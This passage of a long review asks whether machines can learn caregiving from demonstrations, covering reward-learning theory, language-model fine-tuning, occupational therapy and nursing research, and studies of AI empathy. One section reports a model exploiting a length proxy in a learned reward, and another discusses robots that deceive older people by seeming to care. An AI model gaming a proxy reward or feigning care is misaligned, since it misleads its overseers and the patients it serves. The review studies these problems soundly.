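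The informed learner would be right to conclude that the nurses put conversation below pain relief when they had to choose. But that ranking may partly reflect managers' oversight rather than the nurses' own values, since managers can find a missed dose in the chart but usually have no record of a missed conversation.

### Goals and mistakes

Suppose the nurse gets her 45 minutes and spends the last 15 tidying a trolley. She may not care about the frightened patient. Or she may care a great deal but find it hard to be around someone who is afraid, or tidy out of habit. The time-limit argument relies on the assumption that she does what she values, but people often don't.

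Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer without that assumption. They split a person into a reward function *R*, which contains what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and blunders. Her behaviour is then the policy:

π = *p*(*R*).

The learner sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. The nurse's behaviour is compatible with all of these accounts:

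- She wants her patients to do well, and she plans sensibly apart from some human failings.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this routine whatever she wants.
- She wants only to perform exactly these actions, and she does so perfectly.
- She wants her patients to suffer, and her planner is so bad that it always does the reverse of what a sensible one would do for that goal.

All four accounts predict the same actions in every situation, including unrecorded ones, so watching her in more settings can't show which is right. The differences matter when a machine tries to help her get what she wants, because a machine that accepted the last account would harm her patients. Without some assumption about the planner, whatever the machine does, some reward function compatible with her behaviour gives it a loss of at least half the largest possible.

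Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the evidence, does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The accounts in which she wants nothing, or wants only to perform these actions, need little more than a description of her behaviour. The sensible account also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and by how much. People disagree about this, and their judgements vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. The cruel account is about as short as the sensible one, since it adds only two minus signs.

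Critics reply that the argument would also rule out physics. A physicist explains events by laws and starting conditions, and one could always write a silly law that lists everything that happens, yet scientists still expect simplicity to lead them to the real laws. The critics add that if human behaviour really does come from something like goals and a planner, describing them may be the most compact way to describe the behaviour, even if that description is long. The silly accounts of behaviour would then be slightly longer.

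This reply weakens the claim about simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann argued for informally but did not prove. However, it assumes that people have something like a reward function inside them, which is doubtful. It also does little to rule out the cruel account, which recommends the opposite of everything the nurse wants yet is more complex by only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their theorem is "no reason for despair", because people work out what others want all the time. To do this, people must be relying on shared assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that no amount of observation can supply them. A student nurse who watches the trolley being tidied already believes that nurses rarely wish their patients harm, but a machine that starts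 with only recordings would need to get that assumption from another source.

How accurate do such assumptions have to be? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that some small errors can do great damage. One is an error in the discount rate. Suppose a learner assumes that a physiotherapist discounts the future at γ₁, when she really uses γ₂. The terms of the shaping formula then no longer cancel, and leave behind:

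(γ₁ − γ₂) × Φ(*s′*).

The gap between the two rates may be tiny, but Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the leftover can outweigh the real reward. Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale where 0 means the learned reward is equivalent to the true one and 1 means it is the opposite. However small the mistake about the discount rate, they could not guarantee an error below 0.5, the point at which the two rewards are almost unrelated. The same holds for small mistakes about the effects of actions. This matters because most methods assume that people discount at a steady rate, whereas much research suggests that people give extra weight to the immediate future. For example, a physiotherapist may be doing this when they let a tired patient skip an exercise.

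These are worst cases, and a real learner may never encounter them. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that a wrong model of human behaviour can badly distort the inferred reward, but the distortion shrinks as the model improves. Research on how carers depart from their own standards could therefore help a machine learn those standards. Skalse and Abate advise developers to test learned rewards carefully and to combine demonstrations with other evidence.

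### Partial recovery in language models

Developers can still recover useful parts of a goal if they are willing to make assumptions. Text is a favourable place to try. The usual way to train a language model on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict each word, or piece of a word, of an expert's answer. This is behavioural cloning. But Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that under standard assumptions it is also a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so the trained model already contains an implicit reward for every word:

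log π(*word*) = *r* + *V*(*text after the word*) − *V*(*text before it*),

where *r* is the reward and *V* is the model's estimate of how promising the text is so far. This is the potential-shaping formula again, with *V* as Φ and γ equal to 1. Fine-tuning therefore recovers the reward only up to potential shaping, which is the harmless kind of ambiguity. The walking problem doesn't arise, because adding a word to a text has only one result. A nurse who says something reassuring can't be sure how the patient will take it.

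Li and colleagues extracted a reward by comparing the finished model with a copy saved halfway through its training. In a sum about overtime pay, they changed a correct 1.2 to 2.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit. When they used the reward for further training, the models gave better answers than fine-tuning alone had produced. Their method assumes that the experts' choices follow the noisily rational formula with a known β, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies.

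Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe a method called PARED, which learns a reward that people can inspect. It works in four steps:

1. Describe every answer by eight numbers, which include another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics, and the length.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the expert's answers from the model's own.
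3. Reward the model for answers that the classifier takes for an expert's.
4. Retrain the classifier as the model changes, and repeat.

The team used 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children, and had another language model judge the results. Excluding ties, a small model beat its original version in 79.0% of comparisons after fine-tuning alone and in 85.8% after fine-tuning and PARED. Rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly, without learning from the demonstrations how to weigh them, lowered the fine-tuned model's win rate to 73.8%. In this case, the demonstrations contained information about the goal that fine-tuning had not used. With a different small model, rewarding the scores directly led to a higher win rate than PARED, 75.9% to 61.8%.

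Such a reward can go wrong. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and never updated it, it treated length as a sign of expertise. The model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,480, and it won only 58.1% of comparisons. The classifier was rewarding a feature that accompanied good answers as if it were the goal. A care robot could make the same mistake if it learned that good nurses spend longer at the bedside and stayed there without helping the patient. Retraining the classifier fixed the problem with length, which the team could diagnose because length was one of their eight numbers.

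The eight numbers also limit what PARED can learn. If none of them measures whether an answer comforts the reader, the reward can include comfort only by accident. Despite the paper's title, another language model wrote the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method recovers what human experts value.

### Naming the values first

A more direct approach is to tell the learner which values to look for. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of named values. The learner then has two things to work out: what each value means in practice, and how much weight a particular person gives it. For a nurse with two values, the result might look like this:

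*R* = *w*₁ × *safety* + *w*₂ × *comfort*.

Two nurses could agree on what comfort is but weight it differently, and the learner could represent both of them without averaging them. This would suit Harries's four clusters of occupational therapists.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The drivers' values were harder to separate because they were correlated. The method assumes that someone has already identified the right values, that people act mainly on them, and that a weighted sum can combine them. The last assumption fits care poorly, because a nurse may refuse to trade any safety for comfort while a patient is unstable and trade quite freely once he is dying, and a single pair of weights can't represent both. Naming the values doesn't solve the 30-minute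 problem either, because many different weights for comfort would still fit the nurse's rounds.

### Robots that ask

If the recordings can't settle a question, the learner can ask someone. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. In their model, the probability of a movement depends on the product:

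β*ᵢ* × θ*ᵢ*,

where θ*ᵢ* is how much she cares about feature *i* and β*ᵢ* is how much attention she paid to it. If either is zero, so is the product, and the demonstrations look the same. It is a small version of the problem of separating what someone wants from how well she pursues it.

Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep steady whatever they are attending to. It then says, for example, that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind.

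In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved slightly, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, after the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed the person what it would do. Most of the improvement came from the software giving more weight, in the new demonstrations, to what the person did about the named feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The study also made the task easy, because the robot always named the right feature and the researchers had told participants to care about all four features.

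In the full system, a language model first selects the features a typical person would care about, so the robot doesn't ask needless questions about a fork or an apple. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say every learner needs, and it comes from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. It is probably a good guide to laptops and hot coffee, but may be less reliable about what one particular patient finds humiliating.

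More demonstrations from the nurse with 30 minutes would not be enough, because however carefully she thought about the frightened patient, she would still have time only for the medicines and the dressing. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether a feature matters at all, which the nurse could answer in one sentence.

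## What part of care depends on the response of the person cared for?

A robot that is unsure what a nurse values can ask her, but a frightened patient knows better than she does whether he wants company. He may show it by talking, turning to the wall or telling her to go away. Occupational therapists, nurses and philosophers have argued that a patient's response helps determine whether he was cared for well. If so, a record of only the nurse's actions leaves out part of what made them good or bad.

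### Reasoning on three tracks

In the 1980s the American Occupational Therapy Association and its sister foundation paid for a study of how therapists think. They hired an anthropologist, Cheryl Mattingly, who knew nothing about occupational therapists, as she recalls in *The checkers game* (1998), a chapter of her book *Healing Dramas and Clinical Plots*. Over two years, the researchers interviewed, observed and filmed 17 therapists.

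Maureen Fleming, an occupational therapist who worked on the study, concluded that therapists think on three tracks and switch rapidly between them. Procedural reasoning is about the disability and how to treat it. For the woman with the cardigan, the therapist considers whether she can feel her weak hand and whether she remembers to put that arm in first, as therapists usually teach people after a stroke. Interactive reasoning is about the patient as a person and how the two of them are getting on. The therapist reaches towards the sleeve, sees the woman's shoulders stiffen and draws her hand back.

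Fleming called the third track conditional reasoning, for three reasons. The therapist thinks about the woman's whole condition, including what the stroke means to her and her family. She imagines how that condition could change. She recognises that the change is conditional on the woman taking part. A therapist can put a cardigan on someone who takes no interest in it, but she can't teach that person to put it on.

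Mattingly added narrative reasoning, in which the therapist treats today's task as an episode in a life that the patient could lead. In *Therapeutic plots* (1998), another chapter of the same book, she writes that a therapist in each new situation must answer the question "What story am I in?" The therapist can then judge which actions make sense next. Mattingly also quotes an intensive care nurse who says that nursing means moving a child from one point to another, and that tasks are necessary along the way but "performing the task isn't nursing".

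*From Guidelines to Lifelines* (Schønning, Wahlberg and colleagues, 2025) retells one of Mattingly's examples. A therapist hands a comb to a man who has woken from a coma with a severe brain injury and asks him to comb his hair, but he won't. When she tells him it is a good exercise for his balance, he does it, then gains the courage to try other things. She wanted the same movement both times, but the second time it was part of a story he was willing to join.

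Suppose the woman with the cardigan used to sing in a choir that meets in a cold church. The therapist might present the sleeve as a step towards going back. If the woman says she is finished with the choir, the therapist needs a different story, even if the first would have worked well with someone else. But in *Some moments are more narrative than others* (1998), a later chapter of the book, Mattingly accepts that the story can be slight and that therapists and patients easily let it go.

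### When patients say no

For *Cocreation from Emerging Opportunities*, Bontje, Josephsson and colleagues (2022) asked 30 occupational therapists in Japan who worked with older people to tell each other about their cases. One of them, Emiko, had a patient who was dying of cancer. She suggested that he paint, his former hobby, and write farewell letters. He said painting didn't interest him and he had finished his letters. He wanted to wander freely around the hospital, as he used to wander his neighbourhood, but the ward's safety rules forbade it. Emiko dropped her plan, taught him to handle a wheelchair safely, and used his progress to persuade the ward to let him wander.

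Her first plan was good by most standards, and a recording of her proposing it would look like good care. But the plan was wrong for him, and she learned this only because he refused.

Another therapist, Yoko, had a patient who, halfway through a three-month stay, was too tired to practise washing and walking. Two weeks passed with almost no therapy. Then the patient's daughter visited, and Yoko asked the patient to write down how she had spent a typical day before her illness and how she spent one now. When the patient saw the two lists, she remarked that she was behaving like a sick person. She and her daughter talked about how she used to enjoy going out with friends, and they suggested a day centre. Yoko rewrote the therapy goals around that.

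Refusals didn't always lead to a better plan. Junko wanted to prepare a client for life at home, but the client wouldn't discuss practical matters and was in a fragile state of mind. Junko gave up on that and taught the family how to keep the client safe while cooking.

These accounts come from therapists' memories, and Bontje and colleagues didn't ask the clients for theirs. The therapists also disagreed about how much credit they deserved. One introduced a withdrawn woman with arthritis to a craft using plastic beads, and the woman became so good at it that staff and other patients came to her for advice. The therapist put this down partly to luck, while some of her colleagues thought giving people something to do together tends to produce such discoveries. Nobody had planned the woman's new role, so part of the therapist's skill was leaving room for it.

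### Did the researchers find the categories or bring them?

Fleming and Mattingly's categories are now standard vocabulary in occupational therapy, but the evidence for them is thinner than their popularity suggests. Therapists' own reports may not accurately describe how they think. The categories also sort thoughts by topic, so any remark about a diagnosis counts as procedural and any remark about the future counts as conditional. This can't show that therapists think differently in each case. Fleming described intuitive reasoning as difficult to map and gave no details of how she had tried.

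Later researchers often started with the categories and looked for examples. Ryan (1990) and Alnervik and Svidén (1996) asked therapists about a patient's prospects to draw out conditional reasoning. Berndt, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), in *Professional reasoning of occupational therapy driver rehabilitation interventions*, interviewed 12 therapists who help people return to driving. They chose seven types of reasoning as codes in advance and asked, among other things, how a client's story affects the therapist's plans. They report that all seven types appeared and no new ones did, but their design made any other result unlikely.

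Few researchers have examined the types of reasoning. *Professional Reasoning in Occupational Therapy* (Márquez-Álvarez, Calvo-Arenillas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 208 journal articles and found only 18 that focused on them. *Which Clinical Reasoning Models Are Used by Physiotherapists, Occupational Therapists* (Schultz, Virgara and colleagues, 2026) found the three tracks in five of 40 studies of reasoning in practice. In one of the five, therapists relied mainly on the procedural track and used the conditional track least.

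The categories are therefore best treated as a list of things therapists think about. An engineer has no reason to build a machine with three modules to match them. The point that matters for imitation still holds despite the criticism, because anyone watching the films can see a therapist change what she is doing when a patient stiffens or refuses.

### Knowing the patient

Nurses call part of this skill "knowing the patient". *The Phenomenology of Knowing the Patient* (Tanner, Benner and colleagues, 1993) describes two things they mean by the phrase. One is knowing the patient's usual pattern of responses: how he reacts to treatment, his habits, how he copes, how much he can do before he tires, and what his body is like. The other is knowing him as a person. Tanner later built the idea into an influential model of nurses' judgement. *Clinical judgement processes of midwives engaged in in-hospital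 midwife-led births* summarises the model as saying that clinical judgement includes improvising according to how the patient responds.

Knowing a patient's usual pattern helps a nurse notice when something has changed. Massey, Chaboyer and Anderson (2016) reviewed 17 studies in *What factors influence ward nurses' recognition of and response to patient deterioration?*, and knowing the patient was a theme in five of them. A man who always complains about breakfast may be getting worse if he eats it in silence today, though silence at breakfast isn't generally a sign of illness.

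Nurses can also know a patient through the family, as Minick and Harvey describe in a study that Massey and colleagues reviewed. In *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns*, relatives say they notice subtle changes only because they have known the person so well and for so long. Most of the professionals agreed, and some gave examples of relatives who had alerted them to a serious change.

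A machine could learn much of what is normal for a particular patient. It could follow his sleep, movements and meals for weeks and compare each day with his own average, which a nurse who works three shifts a week can't do as thoroughly. But it would learn this from the patient himself. Recordings of nurses with other patients could teach it what to track, but not what is normal for him.

### Touch and presence

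Nurses often learn how a patient is responding through touch. Since the 1970s, researchers have divided touch in healthcare into instrumental touch, which gets a task done, and expressive touch, such as holding a hand, which conveys feeling. *Touch, communication and affect* (Buono, Nygren and Bianchi-Berthouze, 2025) reviews 36 studies and argues that this division is misleading, because the way a nurse turns or washes a patient also communicates something. The review describes touch as lying on a fragile boundary between reassurance and control. Some of the studies treat touch as something the two people produce together, each adjusting to the other.

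The same grip on a patient's wrist, with the same force, might steady a man who is afraid of falling or restrain a man who wants to leave. A pressure sensor would give the same reading for both. The difference depends on what each man is trying to do and how he responds to the grip, which is why passive manikins are poorly suited to recording it.

*Caring touch in intensive care nursing* (Sandnes and Uhrenfeldt, 2022) analysed interviews with eight experienced Norwegian nurses about what touch meant to them. The one main theme, "the speaking body", included eyes and facial expressions. A nurse who strokes a patient's cheek is also watching his face. Only 36% of the studies that Buono and colleagues reviewed included patients' views. Much of what researchers know about how touch feels to patients therefore comes from the people who touch them.

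Presence is harder to define. *Here and now*, a study of nurses in a South African hospital, quotes a definition of caring presence as "connectedness shared between the nurse and the patient". By this definition, presence depends on the patient as well as the nurse. She may sit at the right distance and keep quiet at the right moments, but if the patient feels watched and wishes she would leave, there is no shared connection. The definition is too vague to measure reliably, though patients can say whether they felt alone. It also makes presence good by definition, so it can't show that presence helps.

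### Three philosophers on receiving care

Philosophers who write about the ethics of care have turned these observations into a general claim. Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education who had been a mathematics teacher, gave an early version in *Caring* (1984). For her, caring begins with receptive attention: the carer puts her own projects aside and takes in what the other person is feeling and trying to do, before deciding what he needs. Her energy then flows towards his purposes instead of her own. But this is still only half of it. Noddings defines a caring relation between W and X by two conditions:

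1. W cares for X.
2. X recognises that W cares for X.

The person cared for can recognize care without showing gratitude. A baby who stops crying or a pupil who gets on with her work has received the care. If the person doesn't receive it, the carer may have done nothing wrong, but there is no caring relation between them.

Joan Tronto, a political scientist, divides care into four phases in *Moral Boundaries* (1993). Someone notices a need, takes responsibility for it, and does the work, and then the recipient responds. She pairs these phases with four moral qualities, which are attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Responsiveness means finding out how things look to the recipient instead of imagining oneself in the same position. A volunteer who brings a hot meal to a woman with limited mobility might find it quicker to feed her, although she would rather feed herself.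 Tronto also treats the response as a safeguard, because people who depend on care are easy to neglect or abuse.

The Dutch anthropologist and philosopher Annemarie Mol argues in *The Logic of Care* (2008) that good care is a process of continual adjustment. The book draws on time she spent in a diabetes clinic. A doctor and patient try out a target for blood sugar, see how it affects the patient's body and working day, and change the target, the insulin or the daily routine. Nobody could have worked out the right target beforehand, because it depends partly on whether this patient can live with it. For Mol, the patient's responses include physical events, such as a fall in blood sugar on the way home, as well as opinions.

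Schønning and colleagues observed a nurse adjusting to a patient's responses in a Danish diabetes clinic. Peter, who was 19, didn't like pricking his finger to test his blood, so his nurse offered him a sensor to wear on his arm. When a laboratory result came back high, she highlighted it on her screen but didn't mention it. Later she suggested that he was tired of his diabetes. He denied it, so she asked if he was tired of himself. He told her that every night he resolved to measure his blood sugar the next day, and then forgot. She remarked that he seemed ambitious, and that his blood sugar was holding him back at work. Her first guess had been wrong, or at least he wouldn't accept it, and his denial led her to a better one.

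Noddings, Tronto and Mol give the recipient's response different roles. For Noddings it completes the relation, for Tronto it is a check on the carer, and for Mol it guides the next attempt. They agree that whether an act was good care depends partly on how the recipient responds to it. The response alone doesn't settle the question. A delirious patient who pulls out his drip has responded clearly, but his nurse may still be right to put it back. A patient can also be grateful for a sedative that he would be better off without.

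Two therapists could do the same thing with equal skill and only one of them give good care, because only one has a patient who accepts it. Good care may therefore depend partly on luck. People already separate skill from outcome when they judge surgeons, who can operate faultlessly on a patient who dies. The therapist whose patient refuses may deserve no blame, but the patient still hasn't had good care, and the therapist has to try something else.

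### Would recording the responses be enough?

One remedy is to record how the person being cared for responds, so that a learner can copy how the demonstrator reacts. The robot that learned arm exercises from an occupational therapist did this on a small scale, because the recordings included the patients' movements. With enough film of people being dressed, a system trained to copy caregivers could learn to stop when someone stiffens.

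Long recordings could teach more. A film that followed a nurse and a patient from their first meeting would show what the nurse asked, which guesses she dropped and how she came to understand him. A learner with a memory could copy this way of getting to know people and use it with someone new. Written notes would be a poor substitute. In *Clinical Reasoning* (1994), Mattingly and Fleming call much of therapists' work with the patient as a person an "underground practice" because therapists did it but tended to leave it out of their official records.

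Even perfect film has a limitation, because the people in it are responding to the demonstrator. The expected value of an action *a* depends on the response *r*:

value of *a* = Σ P(*r* | *a*, this person, this carer) × *Q*(*a*, *r*), summed over the possible responses,

where *Q* is how good the action is when the person takes it that way. The recordings reveal how people respond when the carer is a therapist. The learner needs to know how they respond to a machine.

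Suppose a therapist offers people a hand under the elbow. The offer is worth 10 points if the person welcomes it and −5 if not, while waiting is worth 0. In recordings of her work, eight people in ten welcome her hand, so offering is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, and she is right to offer it to everyone. A robot copies her, but only three people in ten welcome its hand. For the robot, offering is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so it would do better to wait. More recordings could not have revealed this, because they show only how people respond to the therapist. They also contain few examples of what to do after a refusal, and seven in ten people refuse the robot.

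People might also respond better to a robot than to a human carer, if they are ashamed to need help from a person but don't mind it from a robot. Either way, someone has to try the robot with people and let it learn from how they respond.

A recorded response can also be hard to interpret. A woman who stops resisting may have come to trust the therapist, or she may have given up. The therapist can ask her, or wait to see if she is withdrawn that evening, but a learner that copies the recording can't ask her anything. Recordings probably also underrepresent some patients. Those who refuse to be filmed may be more likely to refuse other things, so the recordings would contain too few of the refusals a carer could learn the most from.

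### AI replies that people rate as empathetic

Language models have been much better at responding to people in distress than the argument so far would predict for systems trained mostly on other people's words. In the best-known experiment, *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) took 195 medical questions from a public internet forum, each already answered by a doctor, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals who didn't know who had written which answer rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers whose typical answer was 52 words, against the chatbot's 211, so part of the gap may come from differences in time and effort.

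Other studies have found similar results. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons from 2023 and 2024. AI scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of them, and the average advantage was equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale. Both exceptions were in dermatology. All the comparisons used text, and most of the raters were not the patients who had asked for help.

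Conversation is a harder test, because a system has to respond to the answers it gets. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), actors played patients in text chats with either a Google system called AMIE or a primary care doctor, without knowing which. They rated AMIE higher on 25 of 26 scales covering qualities such as listening and empathy. However, the doctors were not used to consulting by text, and the actors weren't ill.

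*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared AI with trained crisis-line workers. Across four experiments with 556 people in all, raters found the AI's written responses more compassionate, even when they knew which ones came from an AI.

Other experiments have found that people respond less well to a message when they believe AI was involved in writing it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, asked people to describe a difficult situation of their own and then sent them a reply. People felt more heard when an AI had written the reply than when a person had, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280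 people medical advice that was identical except for its label. People rated the advice as less empathetic and less reliable when the label mentioned AI, even alongside a doctor, and were less willing to follow it.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these projects, reports nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and was weaker for replies that only showed understanding. Participants who suspected that the supposed human author had used AI gave lower ratings.

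| Study | Who judged the replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Health professionals, unaware of the author | AI rated more empathetic |
| Tu and colleagues | Actors playing patients, unaware of the author | AI rated higher |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues | Outside observers, some aware of the author | AI rated more compassionate |
| Yin and colleagues | People who had described their own situation | AI text made people feel more heard; the AI label made them feel less heard |
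| Reis and colleagues | Members of the public reading medical advice | Same text rated lower with an AI label |
| Rubin and colleagues | Members of the public reading AI replies | Same type of text rated higher with a human label |

The findings are more compatible than they first appear. Rubin and colleagues kept the source of the text the same, so they measured only the label's effect. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts, and a better text can outweigh an unpopular label. Most of these systems were older than today's models, so the studies may underestimate how well AI can now write a sympathetic reply.

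These studies show that AI can write words that people recognise as caring, a real part of the skill that many people expected to be out of reach. But the raters mostly judged a single reply or a short chat, so they couldn't tell whether the writer would notice next week that the person had gone quiet, or drop a plan that the person disliked. Health professionals who read a stranger's forum post also couldn't judge how the stranger took the answer. Someone who wanted a dose and a time, for example, may not welcome a warm reply. Noddings, Tronto and Mol care about this response from the person cared for.

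The strongest evidence from people receiving care comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Half could use Therabot for four weeks while the others waited. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%, significantly more than in the waiting group. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist, though they knew it was a machine. The trial can't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because the researchers monitored the conversations for safety and compared Therabot with no treatment.

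### Does the carer have to care?

These results make it easier to separate two complaints about AI care. The first is that the machine lacks a skill, such as noticing a stiffened shoulder or stopping when someone refuses. Better sensors, training or practice might fix that. The second is that the machine isn't someone who cares, however well it behaves, so no test of performance could answer this complaint.

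On Noddings's definition, the second complaint is decisive. A machine with no concern for the patient fails her first condition, and a patient who believes that it cares is mistaken. *In the hands of machines?* (Robert and Linda Sparrow, 2006) argues that robots that comfort older people by appearing to care would deceive them, and that people have an interest in being loved and looked after in fact as well as in appearance.

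The psychologist Anat Perry makes a different argument in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). Human empathy takes time and effort, which are limited, so a person who gives it shows that the recipient is worth the effort. An AI can produce the same words for a million people at once without effort. Rubin and colleagues' findings fit this argument well, because the label made the most difference when the message was about caring. In the same studies, people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human.

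Others think that a lack of concern will eventually show in the performance. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2022), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that a doctor's emotional engagement directs her attention, so she notices things about the patient that a detached observer would miss. Benner's finding that disengaged nurses did not become experts supports this for people but is weaker evidence about machines, which may direct their attention by other means. If a machine noticed as much as an engaged nurse, this argument would not apply to it, though Perry's would.

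*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) points out serious faults in human empathy. People tire of giving it, and they give more of it to those who are attractive or similar to themselves. Many people have nobody to give it to them. If feeling heard does people good, they may be better off with an AI than with a kind nurse who has no time to listen.

Patients also can't directly observe what their nurses feel. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described how employers in service jobs require staff to display feelings that they may not have. Nurses do this too, and an exhausted nurse's feigned warmth may still comfort a patient. Meacham and Studley (2017), in *Could a Robot Care?*, go further and argue that an exchange of expressive movements makes an encounter caring, whatever the participants feel. On their view, a robot that moved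 in the right way could take part. But a patient who learned that his nurse had felt nothing for him might well feel that he had lost something, even if her conduct had been faultless.

For some tasks, people may prefer a carer with no inner life. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's only a computer*, had people talk to an interviewer on a screen. Those who believed it was fully automated were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was controlling it. A carer who can be moved by a patient can also be disgusted or bored by him, and a patient who needs help on the toilet may be glad to avoid that risk.

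How much it matters that the carer cares seems to depend on the kind of help. When a woman needs help with her cardigan, nearly all of the benefit comes from skill, including noticing how her shoulders respond. A patient who is frightened at night may partly want somebody to have chosen to stay with him. If good care depends partly on how people receive it, their views on whether the carer needs to care should count too. The woman may welcome a machine that steadies her elbow, because then nobody is watching her struggle. The man may want a nurse who has given up her break to sit with him. A hospital can ask them what they prefer, as long as it tells them truthfully who or what is offering the help.

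## What do people learn about caring by watching others?

A student nurse who watches a colleague through a video link is in much the same position as a machine that learns from recordings. She can't feel the patient's skin, and the patient never responds to her. Nursing schools often put students in this position because they have too few teachers and rooms for everyone to practise. In a typical simulation, a few students care for a manikin or an actor while the others watch on a screen next door. Afterwards a teacher leads the whole group in a debriefing, a discussion of what happened. Researchers have often compared the students who watch with those who take part.

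### Watching and taking part

Amechghal, Naciri and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of the learner role in healthcare simulation-based education*, reviewed 15 of these comparisons, with 1,799 learners, most of them nursing students. Eight studies tested knowledge straight after the simulation. Both groups improved in all eight, and seven found no significant difference between them. Most comparisons of clinical reasoning, teamwork and confidence also found no significant difference. This doesn't prove the two roles are equally good, because none of the studies was designed to test for equivalence. An earlier meta-analysis by Delisle and colleagues found that participants had an advantage in skills. None of the 15 studies measured how the learners later treated real patients.

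*Simulation Observers Learn the Same as Participants* (Johnson, 2019) is the most informative study because Johnson tested students before the discussion as well as after it. She randomly assigned 119 nursing students to treat a manikin whose breathing was failing after an opioid painkiller, or to watch on a television in another room. The watchers were not told what to look for. Everyone answered the same ten questions four times, for a score out of 100.

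| When students took the test | Participants | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the simulation | 65.9 | 63.7 |
| After the simulation, before the discussion | 74.4 | 75.7 |
| After the discussion | 86.1 | 85.3 |
| Four weeks later | 73.1 | 71.3 |

The observers gained 12 points after watching for 10 to 15 minutes, before anyone had explained anything, though some of that gain may come from seeing the questions a second time. Averaged over all four tests, participants scored half a point higher than observers, with a margin of error from about 3 points in the observers' favour to 4 in the participants'. Any real disadvantage from watching was therefore small, at least on a multiple-choice test.

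The observers were also watching other students, who presumably made mistakes. A behavioural clone would have copied those mistakes, but the observers could learn from them because they were final-year students who had prepared for the session and had some idea of what a nurse ought to do.

Taking part seems to matter more for manual skills and for coping with emotion. In one small study that Amechghal and colleagues reviewed, some learners practised removing a breathing tube from a dying patient while others watched. Two weeks later, those who had taken part had better technical skills, though the learners had chosen their own roles.

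In *Clinical Simulation in Palliative Care for Undergraduate Nursing Students*, Esteban-Burgos, Moya-Carramolino and colleagues (2024) studied 264 second-year students in Granada. Actors played people in emotionally difficult end-of-life situations. Two students chosen at random from each small group met the actors, while the others watched on a screen. A third set of students took the usual course, with audio-visual materials and group discussion. By the end, 58.0% of those who had met the actors rated their ability to cope with death highly enough to count as "optimal". The figure was 34.6% for those who had watched and 33.3% for those on the usual course, so on this measure watching added almost nothing to ordinary teaching.

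The students rated themselves, and someone who feels able to cope with death may not be good company for a dying person. But the result fits Benner's finding that nurses develop expertise partly by becoming involved with their patients. It also suggests that the encouraging results for observers apply mainly to knowledge a written test can measure.

### What discussion adds

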